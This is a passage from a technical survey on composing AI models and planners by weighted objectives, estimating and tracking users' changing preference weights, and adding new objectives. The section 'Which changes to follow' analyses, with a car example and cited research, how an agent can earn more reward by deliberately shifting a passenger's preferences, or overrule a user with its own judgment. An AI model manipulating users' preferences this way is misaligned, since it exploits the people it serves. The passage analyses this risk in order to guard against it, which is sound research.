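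Another correction runs many drafts side by side. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, give each draft an importance, which changes as the noise falls. For two models with weights 1 − w and w, the logarithm of the importance changes at the rate

−½ · σ² · w(1 − w) · ‖s₁ − s₂‖²,

where σ sets the amount of noise in the process, and s₁ and s₂ are the two models' scores for the current draft. A draft loses importance when the models would move it in different directions. From time to time, the sampler copies important drafts and drops unimportant ones. With enough drafts, this would bring the average speed in the car example down from 52.5 to the correct 51 km/h.

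The correction by Hunt and colleagues needs a trained network to predict disagreement. Skreta and colleagues instead measure disagreement as it happens, using scores the sampler has already calculated, but their method has to generate a whole population of drafts to get one good plan.

*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) extends the method to almost any way of combining models, including ratios that favour what one model produces and another doesn't. The more general formula needs extra calculations at each step. Mattar and Freedman tested it on two-dimensional bell curves, using 100,000 drafts per model to map the whole distribution, and on small images of handwritten digits, which needed far fewer. Neither test involved a robot planning in real time. A fivefold delay may be acceptable for a better picture, but a robot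 that makes a new plan at every step would face that delay each time. TORA uses the plain weighted sum without these corrections.

### Combining robot policies that share a goal

Adding scores has also worked on physical robots, although for a different purpose. In *Compose Your Policies!*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) combine two policies that have learned the same task, aiming to succeed more often than either policy does alone. In their method, General Policy Composition, one policy might use images from an ordinary camera and the other might use data from a sensor that records the scene as points in space.

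In a simulated task of placing an empty cup, the camera policy succeeded 42% of the time and the point-based policy 62%. Combining them with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 raised the success rate to 86%. Over six two-armed tasks, combinations of the same two kinds of policy succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 46% and 65% for the separate policies. On a real robot, the combination placed bottles correctly in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 and 11 for the separate policies, and cleaned a table in 14 of 20, compared with 12 and 7.

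Combining policies does not always help. In a hammering task, the camera policy always failed and the point-based policy succeeded 76% of the time, but the best mixture of the two succeeded only 61% of the time.

Cao and colleagues explain the gains by treating each policy's score as an imperfect estimate of one true score. Averaging two estimates with different errors can partly cancel those errors, so some weighted average is at least as accurate as the better estimate. This argument doesn't apply to preferences, because a fast planner and an energy-saving planner are meant to score actions differently and aren't estimating one true score.

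The weights here also have a different meaning, reflecting how reliable each policy is at a task. The researchers set them by trying values in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the highest success rate. A full search took about two and a half hours in simulation, mostly spent on 200 trial runs per setting. Because the search selected the best of several noisy results, the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. The added delay during use was small. For one pair of policies, producing a short sequence of actions took 0.13 seconds, compared with 0.09 for the slower policy alone.

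Cao and colleagues also tried changing the weights at every denoising step, so that a draft's probability changed at the same rate under both policies. For one pair of weak policies, this raised average success over four tasks to 65%, compared with 41% for the best fixed weights and 39% for the better policy alone. A rule that enforces agreement between policies can do much better than a sum with fixed weights. But the rule determines the weights, so they can't be set to reflect a user's preferences.

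### Plans that depend on good luck

Even with perfect sampling, the exact rule can produce overoptimistic plans when the same action can have different results. The rule multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(R / β), and a trajectory includes events that the agent doesn't control. Lucky events therefore become more likely in the plan than they are in reality.

Suppose the car can take the main road, which is always worth 1 point, or a shortcut across a railway. The crossing is open one time in four. The shortcut is worth 3 points if the crossing is open and 0 if it is closed, so it averages 0.75 points. The reference model picks the two routes equally often, and β is 0.5.

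The rule for whole trajectories chooses the short cut 93% of the time, and in 99% of those plans the crossing is open. The best policy under the same penalty, which can choose the road but not the state of the crossing, takes the short cut only 38% of the time. TORA's inverse dynamics model would not help, because it would receive a plan in which the car is already past the railway and output the steering that leads there.

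The theorem behind TORA allows this. Li and colleagues look for the best distribution over all physically possible trajectories, and note that there may be no policy that produces it in the environment. They list highly random environments among the method's weaknesses. Their training labels could add to the problem, because a recording in which the car found the crossing open by chance will rank above one in which it took the main road. Combining planners can't remove this bias, because each one learned from such labels.

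*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes the same failure in agents that learn by imitating recordings with a high total reward. In its example, one action always gives 1 point and two others are gambles. An agent told to aim for a high reward copies the gambles that happened to succeed. Even unlimited data doesn't help, because the lucky recordings do contain high rewards. Two of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with TORA also learn by imitating high-reward recordings.

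A common approach is for the agent to carry out only the first action of each plan, observe what happened, and then make a new plan. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) calls this closed-loop planning. In open-loop planning, the agent follows its original plan to the end whatever happens. *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports large gains from replanning, including on tasks with random events.

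Replanning helps the agent recover from bad luck but doesn't stop it from taking risks. The car would notice the closed crossing and turn back, but it would already have lost the time. To choose the right road at the start, the agent has to average the reward over everything that might happen after each action, which is how the 2023 paper defines the goal of planning.

*RS-Diffuser* (2026) moves in this direction. Like TORA, it has a planner for states and an inverse dynamics model, but it adds a network that predicts the range of total rewards a plan might earn. The gradient of this prediction steers the denoising, and the user can set the system to avoid, ignore or seek risk without retraining. In the car example, a cautious setting would favour the main road, provided the network had learned how often the crossing is closed.

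## Estimating a person's current weights and following them as they change

Every method of composition needs weights, but few people could say whether their weight for speed should be 0.7 or 0.8. They find it easier to choose between two trips, rate an answer or correct a mistake. A system can infer weights from these responses and revise the weights as it receives more.

### What a weight means

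The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. Suppose one point of speed is a minute saved and one point of energy saving is 10 cents of electricity. A passenger with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values a saved minute as much as four energy points, or 40 cents. If engineers redefine an energy point as a dollar of electricity, a saved minute is worth only 0.4 energy points to the same passenger, and the weights become 0.29 and 0.71. The passenger's preference hasn't changed, but an estimate made with the old reward functions is wrong for the new ones.

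The car's driving also doesn't change in proportion to the weights. Without a KL penalty, the car drives in the same fast style at speed weights of 0.51 and 0.99, but in the gentle style at 0.49. A small estimation error near 0.5 can therefore change the driving completely, though the passenger loses little by it. If the true weight is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51, the loss is 0.12 points.

Some preferences, such as one for the middling style in the hypervolume example, don't correspond to any weights, because a weighted sum never ranks that style first. Its scores of 5 and 5 lie in a dent in the Pareto front, below the straight line between the fast style (9 and 2) and the gentle style (3 and 8). The fast style beats it at every speed weight above 0.43, and the gentle style beats it at every speed weight below 0.6. Even with a KL penalty (β = 1) and a reference model that picks the three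 styles equally often, the car chooses the middling style on at most 24% of trips, whatever the weights.

A passenger who wants every trip to be reasonably fast and reasonably gentle may prefer the middling style to each of the others. An estimator that assumes a weighted sum can't fit both preferences, because preferring the middling style to the fast one implies a speed weight below 0.43, while preferring it to the gentle one implies a weight above 0.6. The estimator has to treat one of the answers as a mistake, and asking more questions won't help.

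A different rule, such as maximising the lower of the two scores, would pick the middling style, but the product rule works only for weighted sums. The problem disappears if the passenger cares about averages over many trips, because alternating between the fast and gentle styles averages 6 for speed and 5 for energy.

### Learning from a few choices

With two objectives and perfectly reliable answers, each question can halve the range of possible weights. The person's choice between the fast and gentle styles shows whether their speed weight is above or below one half, and four well-chosen questions narrow the range to one sixteenth of its original width.

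Real answers are less reliable. The *Bradley–Terry model*, the usual model of such choices, assumes that people choose more randomly when two options are closer in value. The question that halves the range of possible weights compares two options that someone in the middle of that range would value equally. If the person's weights are near the middle, their answer will be close to a coin flip.

*HyRe*, short for hypothesis reweighting, starts with many guesses about what a person wants and shifts its trust towards the ones that fit. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train a reward model with many outputs, or *heads*, on the preferences of a mixed population. A fixed random network attached to each head helps to keep the heads different. A new user then labels a few pairs of responses, and the system sets the weight of each head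 k to

wₖ ∝ exp(−Lₖ),

where Lₖ is the number of the user's choices that the head predicted wrongly. Each mistake multiplies a head's weight by 0.37. If three heads make zero, one and three mistakes, their weights become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

Because the loss only counts mistakes, one careless answer does limited damage. If it also grew with a head's confidence, a single mislabelled pair could reduce a good head's weight almost to zero.

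With five labelled pairs per type of task, HyRe beat the best existing reward models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. It also improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks. It added less than 1% to the computation, because one pass through the network produces the outputs of all the heads.

A test on helpfulness and harmlessness shows how far reweighting can move a model. The numbers are percentages of human choices predicted correctly.

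| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| All heads weighted equally | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| Reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| Reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1 | 73.3 |

For each objective, reweighting achieved about 30% of the gain from fine-tuning. Reweighting can only combine existing heads, so it cannot represent a preference outside their range. Fine-tuning works better when there are plenty of labelled examples.

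HyRe's formula assigns weights to heads. Using it on objectives would be a mistake, because it gives nearly all the weight to the single best predictor as examples accumulate. A passenger who gives speed a weight of 0.6 and energy 0.4 would eventually appear to care only about speed, since speed alone predicts more of their choices than energy alone. A developer can avoid this by treating each possible weighting, such as 60/40 or 70/30, as a separate hypothesis.

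Another way to estimate the weights is to average the evidence instead of adding it up. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated control tasks, including highway driving. The method extracts a set of "preference directions" from the choices of an anonymous crowd, then weights them using a few answers from a new user. However many answers the user gives, a direction that predicts every one with near certainty gets only twice the weight of one that is no better than chance, so several directions can keep substantial weight. But the method then trains a new policy for each user by reinforcement learning, so only the estimation is fast.

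HyRe also counts a head's mistakes on a user's old choices as much as its mistakes on recent ones. If one head has made no mistakes on a user's past choices and another has made 30, the user must give 30 answers that fit only the second head before the two have equal weight. The method therefore suits a new user better than a long-time user whose preferences have changed.

### Choosing which question to ask

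*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the questions. Its system, ID-TAP, has 400 candidate *personas* (written descriptions of how a language model should behave) for each user. For each request, it shows the user two responses written under different personas, asks which is better, and repeats this ten times.

One response comes from the persona that a neural network currently ranks highest. The system picks the other persona, the challenger, by finding the lowest value of

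(estimated gap in quality)² / expected information.

The gap is how far the challenger trails the leader. To calculate the expected information, the system simulates both possible answers and measures how much each would reduce its uncertainty about the ranking. A challenger that trails by 0.1 and offers 0.005 units of information scores 2. One that trails by 0.2 and offers 0.01 units scores 4. The system prefers the first because its score is lower.

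Mao and colleagues tested ID-TAP on seven datasets with simulated users. Each method's final response was compared with one that the same model wrote from the request and the user's history or context, without choosing a persona. In one version of the test, a language model judged the two responses with the aid of a reference answer, and ID-TAP's responses won 83.6% of the time on average, compared with 79.3% for the best alternative.

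In the other version, the simulated user's choices depended on word overlap with the reference answer. On the five datasets from two personalised writing benchmarks, ID-TAP overtook the alternatives after about four rounds. However, the simulated user chose almost at random. Under the stated formula, it would prefer a response with an overlap score of 0.25 to one with 0.20 only 51% of the time, and ID-TAP's average score was about 0.22. Ten such choices seem unlikely to identify a good persona among 400, so the version with the language model judge is better evidence.

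Choosing challengers at random instead of by the rule lowered the normalised overlap score by only 0.005 to 0.020 on three datasets. Ten comparisons per request would also be a lot to ask of a real person, who might have to read 20 responses to get one final answer.

ID-TAP selects a prompt and doesn't estimate objective weights, but a developer could replace its personas with candidate weightings. With three objectives and weights in steps of one tenth, there are only 66 candidates. Mao and colleagues assume that preferences are stable over a short interaction, but allow the best persona to differ between requests. For a new request, the system reuses comparisons from similar earlier requests and limits their total influence to that of the answers from a single request.

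### Updating the weights after every interaction

PREFER updates a set of weights continually from simple ratings. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, use it to write summaries of product reviews. The system groups review sentences into ten *aspects*, such as durability or price, and keeps an estimated weight for each. It selects sentences that match the weights, gives them to a language model to rewrite as a summary, and receives a rating between zero and one. It then changes the weight of each aspect k to

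wₖ ∝ wₖ · exp(η · (rating − usual rating) · zₖ),

where zₖ is the share of the selected evidence about that aspect and η sets the speed of learning. A better rating than usual raises the weights of the aspects that dominated the summary, and a worse one lowers them.

Suppose a user starts with equal weights on durability and price and rates a summary that is 80% about durability 0.9. If their usual rating is 0.6 and η = 1, the weights become 0.54 for durability and 0.46 for price. A rating of 0.3 would have made them 0.46 and 0.54. The system also keeps every weight above a small minimum, because multiplication cannot raise a weight from zero.

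Roy and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of ratings with fixed preferences and measured how well the selected evidence matched the user's true weights over the last 20 rounds. PREFER scored 0.40 and the same system without updates scored 0.10, where zero is the score for evidence spread evenly over all aspects.

They then tested a drifting preference by moving the simulated user's true weight from one aspect to another at a constant rate and then holding it there. The estimate lagged because the system learned about each change only from ratings of summaries it had already written. Afterwards, a version that added some randomness to its sentence selection gradually shifted its weight to the new aspect, while a version that always took the top-scoring sentences recovered only weakly. A system that rarely shows sentences about price gets little evidence from ratings that the user has started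 to care about price.

Learning from ratings also becomes harder as the number of weights grows, because each rating is a single number used to estimate all of them. The randomised version's advantage over fixed weights in matching the user's preferences fell from 0.42 with five aspects to 0.07 with 25.

Roy and colleagues prove that PREFER's accumulated loss stays within an upper bound, which grows with the total preference change. But this loss is a substitute calculated from the ratings, and they state that the theorem doesn't guarantee the system will find the true weights. The learning rate η also shrinks over time, so the system responds more slowly to a change of mind after 1,000 interactions than after ten.

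The large gains came from simulated users whose preferences were based on the same ten aspects the system used. When the ratings came from a separately built set of aspects, updating raised the average rating by only 0.005. With a language model playing five different users for 20 rounds each, the gain was 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.049). In a study, 61 people chose summaries tailored to a given situation over generic ones 70% of the time, but the study didn't test whether the system could learn from their ratings.

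In a comparison on three simulated users, PREFER's average rating over the last fifth of the rounds was 0.70. Another method that also kept explicit weights, and acted on random draws from its estimate of them, did equally well. A 4-billion-parameter language model given recent selections and ratings in its prompt scored 0.47. This favours explicit weights over having a small model infer the preference from its prompt, but a current large model might do much better.

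Corrections can be more informative than ratings, because they include the answer the person wanted. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) simulates a household robot that puts away dishes. The person hands over an object, the robot chooses a place for it, and the person moves it if the choice was wrong. A large model trained in advance supplies the starting values for a small one, and only the small one learns during the task. For both stable and drifting preferences, this worked about as well as continually fine-tuning a large model and took far less computation.

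### How preferences change in practice

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) examined preference changes in more than a million interactions with social media posts. It identified 1,554 sustained patterns of interest, each showing one user's attention to one category over time. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the category. Interest faded in 13% and grew into a new focus in 8%, and about 1% were short bursts.

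On this evidence, assuming that preferences will persist is usually right, but roughly one pattern in five is a lasting change that a system needs to detect. The figures come from a 30-day window, which is too short to show slow changes. The users are also synthetic. To protect privacy, the dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws new histories from the pool, so some apparent changes may reflect differences between people. The data also measure attention to topics, not how people trade off objectives such as speed and energy.

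About 95% of the signals were implicit, such as watching a video to the end or scrolling past it. Someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it or may just be busy, so Jiang and colleagues require repeated evidence before they record a preference. An explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point. They require at least 20 points from such actions to record a lasting preference, but only three for a short-term interest, such as planning a trip.

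They also tested whether AI systems stop using a preference once it has expired. GPT-5.5 with a written summary of the user relied on the outdated preference in 26% of cases. When it used a memory product that retrieves stored facts by similarity, the figure rose to 51%. A stored fact about cruise planning, for example, can closely match a question about holidays long after the cruise is over. Coding agents that searched the user's full history relied on the outdated preference in 37% to 40% of cases.

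### Reacting quickly without following noise

The simplest way to follow a changing weight is a running average. After each trip, the system receives a noisy reading of the passenger's speed weight and updates its estimate:

new estimate = (1 − a) · old estimate + a · reading.

The number a, between zero and one, sets how quickly old readings lose influence on the estimate. The table compares three values of a for a constant weight, a sudden jump from 0.2 to 0.8, and a steady drift of 0.01 per trip, assuming the readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the true weight.

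| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, constant weight | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Trips until the average estimate is within about 0.1 after the jump | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Average lag behind the drift | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Typical total error during the drift | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With a = 0.1, the estimate is steady but takes 17 trips to catch up with the jump. Raising a to 0.5 cuts this to three trips, but the estimate then moves noticeably after every unusual reading. The middle setting is best for this drift but would be worse than a = 0.1 for a passenger who never changes. The best value depends on how noisy the readings are and how fast the person changes, and the system also has to estimate both.

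A fixed value of a also fits poorly with the patterns Jiang and colleagues found, where most preferences persist and a minority change. The system could keep the value of a low most of the time and raise it after several surprising readings in the same direction. It could also let the passenger say "I'm in a hurry", which is much more reliable than one reading inferred from behaviour.

A single running average works poorly when preferences change with a recurring situation. If a passenger is hurried every morning and relaxed every evening, a slow average settles near 0.5 and suits neither trip, while a fast one carries each morning's preference into the evening. Keeping a separate estimate for each situation avoids both errors. ID-TAP applies this idea more loosely by reusing answers from similar requests.

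The readings may also be misleading. A passenger who dislikes the route may give the trip a bad rating, and the system may wrongly infer that they want to go faster. Adjusting the weights can't fix a complaint about something that none of the objectives measures. MATO's automatic reweighting doesn't solve the estimation problem either, because it responds to the text written so far and takes the user's original weights as given.

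### Which changes to follow

Even with a perfect estimate of a person's current weights, the agent must still decide which changes to act on. A passenger stuck in traffic may want speed for ten minutes and regret it later. Another may have decided, after looking at a month of electricity bills, to travel gently from now on. A single reading might show equally large changes in both cases. To help tell them apart, the agent can watch whether the change lasts, or ask whether a new setting is for this trip or for good. A temporary setting can then expire without altering the long-term estimate.

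Changes that the agent causes are harder to deal with. Suppose developers reward an agent according to the passenger's current weights. For a relaxed passenger with a speed weight of 0.2, the gentle style earns the best possible score, 7.0. If the car announces every vehicle that overtakes it, the passenger may become impatient. Once the speed weight reaches 0.8, the fast style earns 7.6, and it earns 9 if the passenger cares only about speed. The agent therefore scores higher by making the passenger impatient, even if nobody intended it to.

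*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an agent for influencing people's preferences. It compares eight standards for what an agent should do when preferences can change, and finds that each either allows influence that people may not want or makes the agent too cautious.

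The car example shows why the choice is difficult. If the agent uses the passenger's original weights, switching from the gentle to the fast style lowers the score from 7.0 to 3.4, so the agent has no reason to encourage impatience. But it would also ignore the passenger who studied their bills and sincerely changed their mind, which defeats the purpose of adapting.

Judging by the final weights means respecting that decision, but also approving of the announcements, because the newly impatient passenger values the fast style at 7.6 and the gentle one at 4.0. People's later approval of an influence is weak evidence that it was good for them if the influence produced that approval.

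A compromise is to use the weights the person would have had without the agent's influence. These can still change with age, a new job or independent reflection, but nobody can observe them directly. A company could give some randomly chosen users an agent that doesn't adapt, and compare how they change with how other users change. That would measure the agent's average influence, not its effect on a particular passenger. Using these weights also excludes helpful influence, such as telling the passenger that driving fast uses far more electricity than they thought.

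One could instead estimate what the person would want after careful thought with good information. This standard would discount preference changes caused by a passing mood and accept those caused by learning a useful fact. But someone has to decide what counts as careful thought, and if the agent decides, it can use that judgment to overrule what the person asks for.

The most cautious standard permits an action only if it improves on a default under both the old and the new weights. If the default is to choose the fast and gentle styles equally often, it scores 5.2 for the relaxed passenger and 5.8 for the impatient one. The fast style would leave the relaxed passenger worse off than the default, and the gentle style would leave the impatient one worse off. So the agent has to keep choosing at random, which is safe from manipulation but gives neither version of the passenger the style they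 prefer.

With composition, developers train each single-objective model on a fixed reward before any user's weights enter the system, so the training doesn't directly reward changing those weights. Training an agent from start to finish on user satisfaction can reward such changes. But a single objective can also reward influencing people. For example, a model trained to maximise viewing time might learn to make people want more videos.

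An agent can also influence a user's preferences without being rewarded for it. If a review system shows mostly evidence about durability, its user may start to care more about durability and rate those summaries higher, which raises the weight on durability further. Social media feeds may have contributed to the patterns in PersonaMem-v3 in the same way, since people can return only to topics they keep seeing. The randomness that helped PREFER follow a drifting preference would also weaken this feedback loop, because the user would keep seeing evidence about other aspects.

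## Adding and removing objectives

Changing the weights can't help when a passenger cares about something that no objective covers. Suppose a passenger with weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for energy saving starts to feel sick on winding roads. The car has no objective for comfort, so its developers have to create one. Li and colleagues present easy addition and removal of objectives as a main advantage of TORA, since each planner trains independently. The product rule holds for any number of objectives, but developers can still choose the data, training settings or weights badly.

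### The procedure for adding an objective

1. Collect comparisons that concern only the new objective. A rater, or a measurement such as sideways acceleration, picks the more comfortable of two trips and ignores speed and energy use.
2. Put the new reward on the same scale as the old ones, for example by standardising all of them on the same set of trips.
3. Train a new single-objective model from the same reference model as the others, with the same algorithm and the same β.
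4. Choose a weight for the new objective and reset the old weights.
5. Retest the trade-offs that users already rely on. The old models haven't changed, but their combination has.

DPO discards the reward scale, so developers who use it have to compare the finished models instead. If the new model's log-ratios to the reference model vary twice as much as the other models' do over the same trips, halving the new model's weight compensates for the difference.

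### Resetting the weights

A weight of 0.25 on comfort leaves 0.75 for the old objectives. Multiplying each old weight by 0.75 gives 0.45 for speed, 0.30 for energy and 0.25 for comfort. Speed still counts one and a half times as much as energy, but both count a quarter less than before. This changes how the car drives even when comfort doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the fast and gentle styles are equally comfortable, the reference model picks them equally often, and β = 1. Adding comfort then reduces the share of trips driven fast from 77% to 71%, the same effect as raising β by a third.

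If the developers leave the old weights alone, the three weights sum to 1.25, and the reference model counts 1.25 times in the product. This does no harm when the reference model is neutral, but most reference models favor some behaviors over others. Suppose this one drives gently on 80% of trips. The table shows how often the car drives fast after the developers add one objective, or four in succession, none of which favors either style. Each new objective gets a weight of 0.25. When the developers rescale, they multiply all the existing weights by 0.75 at each addition.

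| Treatment of the weights | Before | One added | Four added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled to sum to one | 45% | 38% | 27% |
| Not rescaled | 45% | 37% | 17% |
| Not rescaled, reference model included | 45% | 45% | 45% |

After four additions without rescaling, the car drives fast less often than the reference model does, although the passenger's weights favour the fast style.

The last row uses the general formula, which keeps the reference model as a component. In terms of logarithms, the combination is

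reference + w₁ · (model 1 − reference) + w₂ · (model 2 − reference) + …

The same pattern works for a diffusion planner's noise predictions and for averaged parameters. Without it, a planner whose components all made the same prediction would remove 25% too much noise at each step, and an averaged model's parameters would be about 25% too large.

Rescaling the weights is right if the passenger wants comfort at the expense of speed and energy, while keeping the old weights is right if they care about speed and energy as much as before and now care about comfort too. But if the old weights are kept, each added objective moves the agent further from the reference model, into behaviour on which the single-objective models have had less training.

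### Counting the same thing twice

Gentle driving tends to be both comfortable and economical. In the extreme case, each style scores the same on comfort as on energy saving. Rescaling then puts a weight of 0.55 on gentle driving and 0.45 on speed. With a neutral reference model, the share of fast trips falls from 77% to 35%, so the passenger, who asked for a little more comfort, now gets the gentle style most of the time.

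This can be correct, since someone may value low bills and comfort separately. But the old weights probably came from choices the passenger made before comfort was an objective. If the passenger chose gentle trips partly to avoid feeling sick, the estimator could only count those choices as concern for energy, so the weight of 0.4 already includes some of the value of comfort. Rescaling doesn't fix this, but developers can correct it by scoring the old trips for comfort and estimating all three weights again from the same choices.

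The developers can also measure the overlap before training anything. Suppose a trip that saves one more point of energy typically gains 0.6 points of comfort. A comfort weight of 0.25 then adds 0.15 to the effective weight on energy, raising it from 0.30 to 0.45, the same as the weight on speed. To compensate, they can lower the energy weight or redefine comfort to cover only what energy use doesn't predict, such as sharp cornering.

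### When the recordings contain no suitable behaviour

TORA's training comparisons all come from existing recordings. If every recorded driver took bends fast, the comparisons may show which bends were less unpleasant, but they include no comfortable ones. The KL penalty also keeps the new model close to what the drivers did. Suppose the reference model gives slow cornering a probability of one in a million. With β = 1 and a comfort weight of 0.25, slow cornering would have to score 55 points higher on comfort than ordinary driving to become as likely.

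Adding policies can reduce what an agent is able to do. The tabular method that Vitenko and colleagues tested adds Q-values only for situation-action pairs that every selected policy has recorded, so each added policy can only shrink the usable set. If each policy covered a random 80% of pairs, two policies would share 64% of them and four would share 41%.

Hayes and colleagues suggest keeping an archive of the agent's experience, from which it could learn a new objective offline. The archive has to contain the measurements the new objective needs. For example, old trips can't be scored for comfort if the archive lists only speed and electricity. Hayes and colleagues also describe an agent that, while learning, identifies states unlike the others and creates its own rewards for them, so that it can adjust quickly if a user later defines an objective involving those states.

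### Replacing the reference model

New recordings of slow cornering don't help the reference model until it is trained on them, so the developers may have to retrain it. They will also want to replace it when a better model becomes available. A single-objective model trained from the new reference model doesn't share a starting point with the old ones, so it is safest to retrain the old ones from the new reference model too.

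There is an exact way to reuse the old models, as long as the developers also keep the old reference model:

p(τ) ∝ q_new(τ) · (p₁(τ) / q_old(τ))^w₁ · (p₂(τ) / q_old(τ))^w₂ · …

Each ratio recovers an objective's reward, which doesn't depend on the reference model. If the old models are perfect, the result is the best policy under a KL penalty towards the new reference model. In practice, the ratios are least reliable for responses that the old reference model would rarely have produced, and a better model is likely to produce many of those. The system also has to run both reference models and every single-objective model, so three objectives require five models.

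Parameter differences can sometimes be reused after a smaller change to the model. Shahriar and colleagues found that theirs transferred between fine-tuning stages of the same model. These differences can't be applied to a model with a different architecture, because it has no matching parameters. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem in MATO by describing each objective in words. A new model then needs no new training, though it may respond to the same words differently.

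### The cost of each further objective

Three objectives form three pairs that can conflict, five objectives form ten pairs, and ten objectives form 45. Each correction network that Hunt and colleagues trained for step-by-step agents covers only one pair of policies, so these networks would not work for a combination of three policies.

Luo and colleagues varied the number of preferences per question from two to ten. Scores generally fell for every method as the number grew, including ordinary prompting, so composition isn't the only cause. Ten randomly chosen requests may be harder than two to satisfy in one answer.

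Training time depends heavily on the algorithm. For helpfulness and humour on an 8-billion-parameter model, Luo and colleagues report 131 hours of training for MOD, or about 66 hours per objective. RiC, a weight-conditioned model trained by supervised fine-tuning, took 3.4 hours for both objectives together. At those rates, retraining the whole conditioned model after every addition would take far less time than training one more component for MOD.

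### Adding a third and fourth objective to a language model

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of adding an objective later in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. For each objective, they used DPO to train two copies of a starting model, one on ordinary preference labels and one on the same labels swapped. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first's gives a *preference vector*, and adding the vectors to the starting model combines the objectives. A new objective takes two more training runs, but the merged model runs at the usual speed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training all four copies for helpfulness and harmlessness took four hours on eight GPUs.

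The researchers then added psychological support and honesty to a 3-billion-parameter model that already combined helpfulness and harmlessness. Higher scores are better, but scores in different columns aren't comparable because each column comes from a different reward model.

| Vectors added to the starting model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
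| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same plus support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same plus honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

After the additions, the final model beat the starting model on all four objectives, but the two new vectors together removed a third of the earlier gain in helpfulness and 16% of the gain in harmlessness. Every vector kept its full strength throughout, so rescaling can't explain the loss. Either the vectors interfered with each other, or the merged model had moved too far from its starting point.

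The effect of adding a vector also depended on which vectors the model already had. Adding the honesty vector raised helpfulness from 1.39 to 2.27 when the model had only the first two vectors, but barely changed it, from 1.04 to 1.01, when the model also had the support vector. A developer who tested honesty only on the smaller combination would have wrongly expected a large benefit in the larger one.

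Liang, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully resolve conflicts between objectives. They report one run at one setting of the strengths, and don't compare it with a model trained on all four objectives together. The run shows that a third and fourth objective can take effect without retraining the first two, but not how close the outcome comes to the best available compromise.

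Several other modular methods try to reduce interference. *OrthAlign* (2025) trains one model on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in that order, and restricts the weight changes for each new objective to directions that should not disturb the earlier ones. With two objectives, it beat the best-balanced alternatives by about 8% on average, and it stayed ahead after the third was added. This does test adding objectives one at a time, but it produces a single model with no separate components for a user to reweight.

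A small overlap between adapters' parameters doesn't guarantee a small effect on behaviour, because each adapter changes the signals that the others receive in later layers. *PermDoRA* (2026) compares two kinds of low-rank adapter trained on separate fields of knowledge. The adapters pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 in one model and 0.10 in another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. One kind overlapped slightly less than the other, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they combined.

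*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) presents TrinityX, which trains separate modules for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, then uses a learned router to set how much each contributes for a given input. The router is trained with all three modules present, so the results provide little evidence about adding an objective later. A fourth module would need a router trained to include it.

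### Evidence from agents that act

The experiments by Li and colleagues don't test TORA's claim about adding and removing objectives, because every task had two fixed objectives. No one has measured how adding a third planner changes the errors that come from summing scores at noisy stages of a plan.

In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) changed the number of objectives while an agent was running. Each objective has its own policy. At regular intervals the policies bid for control, and the highest bidder chooses the actions until the next auction. Bidding reduces a policy's reward, which discourages it from bidding high when little is at stake.

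In their main test, a robot delivers food to moving cats on a 30 × 30 grid before they wander off. Each cat is an objective. The researchers trained the system with eight cats, then ran it with up to 14 by adding copies of the same policy, without retraining. The robot kept serving every cat, although more requests expired as the number of cats grew. With eight cats, the version in which every bidder pays scored 72.5, compared with 51.8 for the best single policy trained on a combined reward.

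A copied policy works for a ninth cat because the goal is of a familiar kind, but a car trained only for speed and energy has no policy to copy for comfort. In another test, Shabadi and Mallik included a different kind of objective, battery charging, and the robot ran out of power 0.07 times on average, compared with 3.81 for a single policy. But they trained the charging policy together with the others rather than adding it later. The single policy was also trained on an unweighted sum of rewards, while the evaluation gave some cats priority. Policies also learn to bid against the competitors they train with, so an unfamiliar policy could disrupt their bidding.

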